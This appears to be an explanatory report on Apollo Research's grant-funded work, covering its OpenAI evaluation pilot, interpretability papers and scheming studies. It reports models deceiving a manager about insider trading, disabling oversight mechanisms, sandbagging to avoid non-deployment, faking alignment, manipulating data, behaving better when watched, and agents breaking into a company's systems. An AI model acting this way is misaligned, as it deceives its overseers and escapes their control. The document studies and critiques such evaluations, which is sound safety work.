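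The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted Apollo's terms for publishing its findings. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something or if redactions weaken a conclusion.

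These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide that it has withheld something, but they don't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

Other critics focused on access to OpenAI's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four organizations could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet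 existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly through its head of research, Alex Meinke, who wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision during talks.

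Such a dispute was possible because OpenAI had promised in the original announcement to give access in the first stage to "selected" models and versions saved during training, without specifying how many. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could not answer all four of its questions, because records of one part of one model's training would not show, for example, whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale also concluded that the access was insufficient.

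According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo accepted the pilot despite saying that its terms did not meet Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo may have wanted the access badly enough to compromise, or it may have thought an imperfect pilot was better than none.

Meinke's complaint is some evidence that Apollo is willing to criticize a company it depends on for access. But the complaint was about the terms of the work, and Apollo might find it harder to publish an unfavorable finding about OpenAI's models. As of 5 December 2026, the pilot was at an early stage and the two sides were still negotiating.

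## What the research of the grant period found

During the grant period, Apollo published tests of deception and research on interpretability. The grants were for the whole organization, so only timing and staffing connect them to these papers. Open Philanthropy awarded the first grant about five months before Apollo's best-known early experiment. It awarded the second in the month Apollo released three interpretability papers, too late to have paid for much of the work on them. Apollo's main study of scheming came seven months after the second grant.

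Apollo employed most of the authors, so salaries are the most likely link between the grants and the research. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, also contributed much of the computing for one of the interpretability papers. That paper built on a technique that its co-authors Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun had written about in December 2022, before Apollo existed.

### The insider trading experiment

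For the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model managed a simulated stock portfolio. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup. To put the model under pressure, the researchers sent it an email from a manager saying that the company was struggling and needed a better next quarter. Another employee gave the model an insider tip that would make one trade very profitable. The researchers then asked the model to report to the manager on what it had done.

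In some runs the model hid its real reason for the trade. Its chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer, included "I can't admit to acting on insider information". The researchers had given the model a motive to deceive the manager, and Summerfield and colleagues cite the result as evidence that models may deceive spontaneously.

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote the paper, had studied a single scenario, so they called their finding an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely such behavior was in practice.

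Apollo Research (2024) reported that key decision-makers saw the demonstration at the summit and that the BBC and Bloomberg mentioned it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited it in a statement for a US Senate forum, and Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited it in a speech on AI and the law.

### The interpretability papers of May 2024

Apollo's other area of research was interpretability. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these activations down into "features", the basic concepts the model computes with. This is difficult because a model can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

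One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers usually train it to minimize

‖a − â‖² + φ‖c‖₁

Here a is the original activations, â is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and c lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, and φ sets the balance between the two.

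*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) argued that accurately reconstructing a model's activations is the wrong goal for a sparse autoencoder. The size of an error in the activations may be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions, so the autoencoder can waste features on patterns in the data that the model hardly uses.

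Their "end-to-end" method puts the reconstruction back into the model, runs the remaining layers and compares the final predictions. It minimizes

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

where the KL divergence measures how far the new predictions, ŷ, are from the original ones, y. The model itself stays fixed. Since it might still reach the same predictions by a different route, the researchers also tried a version that penalizes changes to the activations in later layers.

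They tested all three methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. These are the results for three autoencoders, trained on the same layer, that preserved the model's performance about equally well:

| Training method | Average features active at once | Dictionary features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
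| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new methods needed at most about half as many active features as the standard one. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to run, but giving the standard method more training data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap in active features.

The version that included later layers was more convincing. When the researchers repeated the training from another random starting point, the simpler end-to-end method produced quite different features, which means that many different sets of features could produce the same predictions. Adding the later layers made the features much more consistent, and they were at least as easy to interpret as the standard ones, according to automated scoring. This was a clear technical improvement, but the researchers tested it on a small model and did not try to detect deception with it.

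Apollo's more ambitious project mostly failed. Researchers use sparse autoencoders on the assumption that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler possibility that a layer holds no more features than dimensions, in which case researchers would only need to find the right directions.

Their method first uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to measure how much a layer's activations vary along different directions, and drops the directions with almost no variation. It then calculates how each remaining direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect, and rotates the rest so that each should interact with as few features in the next layer as possible.

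The method worked fairly well on a small image classifier. It isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis had spread that distinction over several directions. When the researchers used the true labels to correct the value along the single direction, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood the direction's role.

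The results were more mixed for small models trained to do a kind of arithmetic. The method removed more irrelevant features than principal component analysis did, but the remaining features were not clearly easier to interpret. In one part of the network, interactions between the remaining features were sparser in only three of the five models.

In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but principal component analysis gave very similar results. The researchers could make little sense of most of the other directions they examined. With either method, they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the model's loss rose by 0.1, so the new method had little advantage.

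Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their starting assumption was wrong for language models. That would fit their impression that sparse autoencoders, which don't make this assumption, found features that were easier to interpret. The uneven results on the arithmetic models also support Apollo's later admission that it moved to large models too soon.

### Where the interpretability work went

In January 2025 Apollo published another approach, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Instead of breaking down a network's activations, the researchers broke down its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. They wrote the full set of parameters, θ, as a sum of components:

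θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The aim is to find components that correspond to separate mechanisms, with only a few of them active on any one input. If the method works, researchers should be able to remove any combination of inactive components without changing the output much.

Apollo's website lists no newer research under interpretability. By June 2025 three of the main researchers, Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, were at the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo does not appear to have publicly explained why they left.

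At Goodfire they continued this work. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey called the earlier method "impractical" because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement could handle slightly larger and more complex models.

The next version worked on a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test of inactive components harder by searching for the removals that would do the most damage. They found components whose roles they could interpret, and edited the model by hand to change how it predicted emotions.

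They also argued that activation-based methods are hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing, which makes a model difficult to edit precisely. The same limitation applies to the sparse autoencoders that Braun and Sharkey had improved at Apollo.

This research continued after the grants ended, but its later progress took place at another organization. No one has yet shown that the method works on models like those Apollo wanted to audit.

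### In-context scheming

In December 2024 Apollo published a broader study of deceptive behavior, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. "In-context" means that a model gets its goal from the text it is working with, and also learns from that text that its developers want something else. The researchers did not train the models to have hidden goals.

In one type of test, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to pursue this at all costs. The model then came across information suggesting that its developers had a conflicting goal. It also had an opportunity to pursue its own goal by unethical means, such as disabling an oversight mechanism.

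Another test looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics but let it learn that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without that information, and stated in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

Five of the six models Apollo tested showed an ability to scheme in such situations: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Apollo also looked at whether o1 would deny its actions when asked follow-up questions.

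### Capability or inclination?

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (previously the AI Safety Institute), one of Apollo's customers. They thought the evidence was too weak to show whether current models schemed, but did not dismiss the possibility of scheming.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compared research on AI scheming to research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

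The equivalent problem in scheming tests is that the researchers' instructions may produce the behavior. If researchers tell a model that nothing matters except its goal, and it then disables an oversight mechanism, it may be following the more forceful of two conflicting instructions. This would show that the model is capable of harmful behavior, but not that it is inclined to behave that way without such instructions.

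Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another was better. If its choice of dessert varied as much as its choice between obeying and resisting its developers, the sinister scenario would add little evidence that it tends to scheme.

The objection applies to some of Apollo's claims more than others. The title of the 2024 paper refers only to what models are "capable of", and *Scheming research*, a web page summarizing Apollo's work, adds the condition "when strongly nudged". The experiments support both statements. But the paper's abstract also states that models "readily engage in such behaviours", which suggests that they are inclined to do so. Tests with such forceful instructions cannot establish that.

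Obedience explains the insider trading result less convincingly, because the model was under pressure to make money and went further by deceiving its manager. However, the model may have been playing the part of a dishonest trader. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose willingness to play a gangster is little evidence of how they behave offstage.

In Apollo's later tests, models differed enough to suggest that the scenarios alone do not determine the results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on in-context scheming, while an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model Apollo had studied. But some models may just follow forceful instructions more literally than others.

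A capable model could be dangerous even without an inclination to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues accepted this but thought the risk was much less serious, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. Obedience is less reassuring if the person giving the instructions is malicious or careless.

They also criticized how researchers presented their findings. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies claiming evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed by July 2025, although a workshop at a machine learning conference had accepted the trading paper for a talk. They praised Apollo for warning that a note on Claude Sonnet 3.7 was less rigorous than its published papers, but pointed out that people who cite such work often leave out the warning. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cautions that results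 from staged tests are easy to misread.

In its first year, Apollo worked on evaluations of "precursors" to scheming, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. Apollo later reported that these had "limited predictive power" for its tests of in-context scheming. This makes it harder to rule out scheming on the grounds that a model lacks one of the supposed precursors.

### Training models not to scheme

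In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of whether training could prevent scheming. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Apollo reported that the training significantly reduced covert misbehavior in the tests but did not eliminate it.

The result was hard to interpret because the models had become better at recognizing tests. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, recognizing a test can suppress a model's visible scheming without changing its underlying aims. The researchers relied on reading the models' chains of thought, and warned that training that made these less transparent could make scheming much harder to detect.

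A model that recognizes a test may look less inclined to scheme than it is, which complicates the argument over contrived scenarios. Forceful instructions may have the opposite effect. More realistic scenarios could reduce both problems.

Summerfield and colleagues were also skeptical of some claims about test recognition. One study, co-authored by Hobbhahn, found that models could often tell whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The critics replied that sorting transcripts is different from a model knowing that it is being tested.

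In May 2026, Apollo Research wrote that extensive reasoning about oversight can emerge naturally when companies train leading models, and that models appear more aligned when they reason about it. This suggests that some models adjust their behavior when they think someone may be watching, which is more relevant than an ability to classify transcripts.

In a July 2026 study, Apollo examined whether models are misbehaving less because they are better aligned or because they have learned what their graders reward. It found that the reinforcement learning that companies use in production, which trains models by rewarding good results, makes them more reward-seeking. This is more direct evidence about models' inclinations than the 2024 tests provided, because it concerns a tendency that training strengthens. But reward-seeking is not the same as scheming, because a model can seek reward without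 having any hidden long-term aim.

### Use by companies and governments

Apollo began testing OpenAI's models for scheming in the months after the second grant. Its results appeared in the models' system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The first of these cards, in August 2024, covered GPT-4o, which Apollo judged unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

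The following month Apollo reported that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple in-context scheming. The model had sometimes pretended to be aligned during testing and had manipulated data to make its actions look more acceptable.

Apollo also tested the full version of o1 before release. It found that o1 could do basic in-context scheming and sometimes used it as a strategy. OpenAI published the system card on 5 December 2024, the same day as Apollo's paper. OpenAI still released the model, but the finding gave the public an outside assessment of the risk.

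By July 2026 Apollo listed 16 such entries on its website, 12 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition Apollo had seen. In the most recent entry, Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with, which is reassuring only if those models were safe.

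Hobbhahn presented Apollo's concerns to the US Senate on 30 September 2026. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists him as a witness alongside Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR; a law professor; and an executive from the cybersecurity company Dragos. Much of the hearing concerned the Hugging Face incident that July, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

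In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argued that AI's capabilities were outpacing efforts to align it. As an example of fast progress, he wrote that Claude had made the code for training a small model three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Apollo Research summarized him as warning that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, which is consistent with Apollo's findings on test recognition.

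Hobbhahn defined scheming as models knowingly deceiving people "to pursue their own goals", and wrote that concerns about it were no longer confined to thought experiments. Summerfield and colleagues had questioned such language because the tests had not established that models have goals of their own. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke into a real company's systems, which partly answers the complaint that the evidence comes from fictional scenarios. But the break-in alone does not show that the agents were hiding their aims from their developers.
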